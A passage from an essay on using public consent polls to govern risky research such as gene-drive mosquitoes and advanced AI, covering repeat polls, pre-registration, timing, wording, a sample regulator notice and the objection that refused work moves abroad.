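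Asking again is not always dishonest. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Nice Treaty in 2001 and approved it in 2002, then did the same with the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and 2009. Critics accused the government of making people vote until they gave the right answer. The government replied that voters were judging a different offer because it had obtained new guarantees, for example on neutrality. That is a fair defence, but nobody proposed another vote after either treaty was approved. A rule that allows another poll after a material change should apply to approvals as well as rejections.

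An organiser can also run ten polls quietly and publish the most favourable one, which has the same effect and is harder to detect. Drug trials had this problem, and the remedy was to make researchers register their plans in a public database before they start. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials on heart disease funded by one American institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a clear benefit on their main measure. Afterwards, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things had changed too, so registration may not explain the whole drop. For a consent poll, the organisers would register the questions, the briefing, the sample and the decision rule, and an unregistered poll would not count towards the decision.

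Polling too late is a subtler mistake. Oxitec had spent five years on its trial by the time Key Haven voted, and the SCoPEx team had booked its launch site before anyone consulted the Sámi. Once the money is spent, the organisers badly need a yes, and respondents may feel that a no would waste it. A funder can avoid this by paying for the design first and withholding the rest of the money until the poll is over. A poll can also come too early, because people cannot judge a project that barely exists. A small poll before the main funding and a full one before the dangerous stage would address both problems.

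The polls on emergency trials and AI showed that leaving out undecided respondents or counting them as a yes can raise a result by ten points or more, so the registered rule should state that the percentage is a share of all respondents. This makes approval harder to win, and some people will complain that it gives the indifferent a veto. But the organisers can respond by explaining the project better, whereas people whose silence counted as a yes may not learn about it until something goes wrong.

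None of this helps if the question is slanted, so the organisers should let committed opponents review the wording, and should publish any objection they reject. An opponent would surely have asked why the Florida question described what the mosquitoes might prevent but not what people feared. Supporters need the same right, or the wording will be slanted against the research instead.

A regulator could put all of this in a short notice before the first interview:

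> We will poll 1,500 adults nationally on each of two wordings, and 1,000 adults in the district around the laboratory. Supporters and opponents have reviewed both wordings, and their remaining objections are attached. The project may apply for a licence only if the 95 percent interval for approval lies above 60 percent for both national wordings and above 50 percent in the district. "Don't know" counts as not approving. If the project fails this test, it may not seek approval again for two years unless its design changes substantially. If it passes, the approval ends after two years or after any such change. We will publish every result within 30 days.

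### If the work moves abroad

The most common objection is that a refusal achieves nothing, because another country will do the research anyway, perhaps less carefully. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long called for an AI agency, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) rejects a permanent ban by one country alone.

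The objection is sometimes right. Key Haven's refusal moved the mosquitoes to other islands. But refusing increases the overall risk only if the chance that the work moves, multiplied by its risk elsewhere, is greater than its risk at home. People who raise the objection often skip this calculation. Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of causing a global disaster if it goes ahead at home. If it is refused, there is a 70 percent chance that a foreign laboratory will run it, with a 2 percent chance of disaster. Refusing then leaves a risk of 0.7 × 2 percent, or 1.4 percent, which is worse than allowing the project. If the chance that the foreign laboratory runs it is below 50 percent, refusing is safer.

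This calculation assumes that going ahead at home would stop the foreign project. If the foreign laboratory has a 70 percent chance of running its project either way, going ahead at home raises the total risk from 1.4 to about 2.4 percent, and refusing is safer no matter how risky the foreign project is. In a race, a home project might make a foreign one more likely. The objection therefore depends on evidence that the home project would replace the foreign one, and such evidence is rarely available.

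Every country can argue that others will go ahead even if it refuses. If that argument were always good enough, no public could ever refuse anything. Some refusals have spread to other countries. In 1978, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Nine years later, countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol to phase the chemicals down. Giving up CFCs was easier than giving up advanced AI would be, because there were cheap substitutes and the military stakes were far lower.

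How much a refusal achieves depends on which country refuses. A country with few AI laboratories would mostly give up its influence over how others build the technology. The United States has many of the leading companies, so its refusal would remove a large part of the effort and give it something to offer China in return for Chinese limits. The superintelligence bill, as Sanders and Casar describe it, would make such agreements official policy, along with export controls. A public that fears a foreign rival more than its own laboratories could make its refusal conditional on an agreement, if the organisers include that option in the poll.
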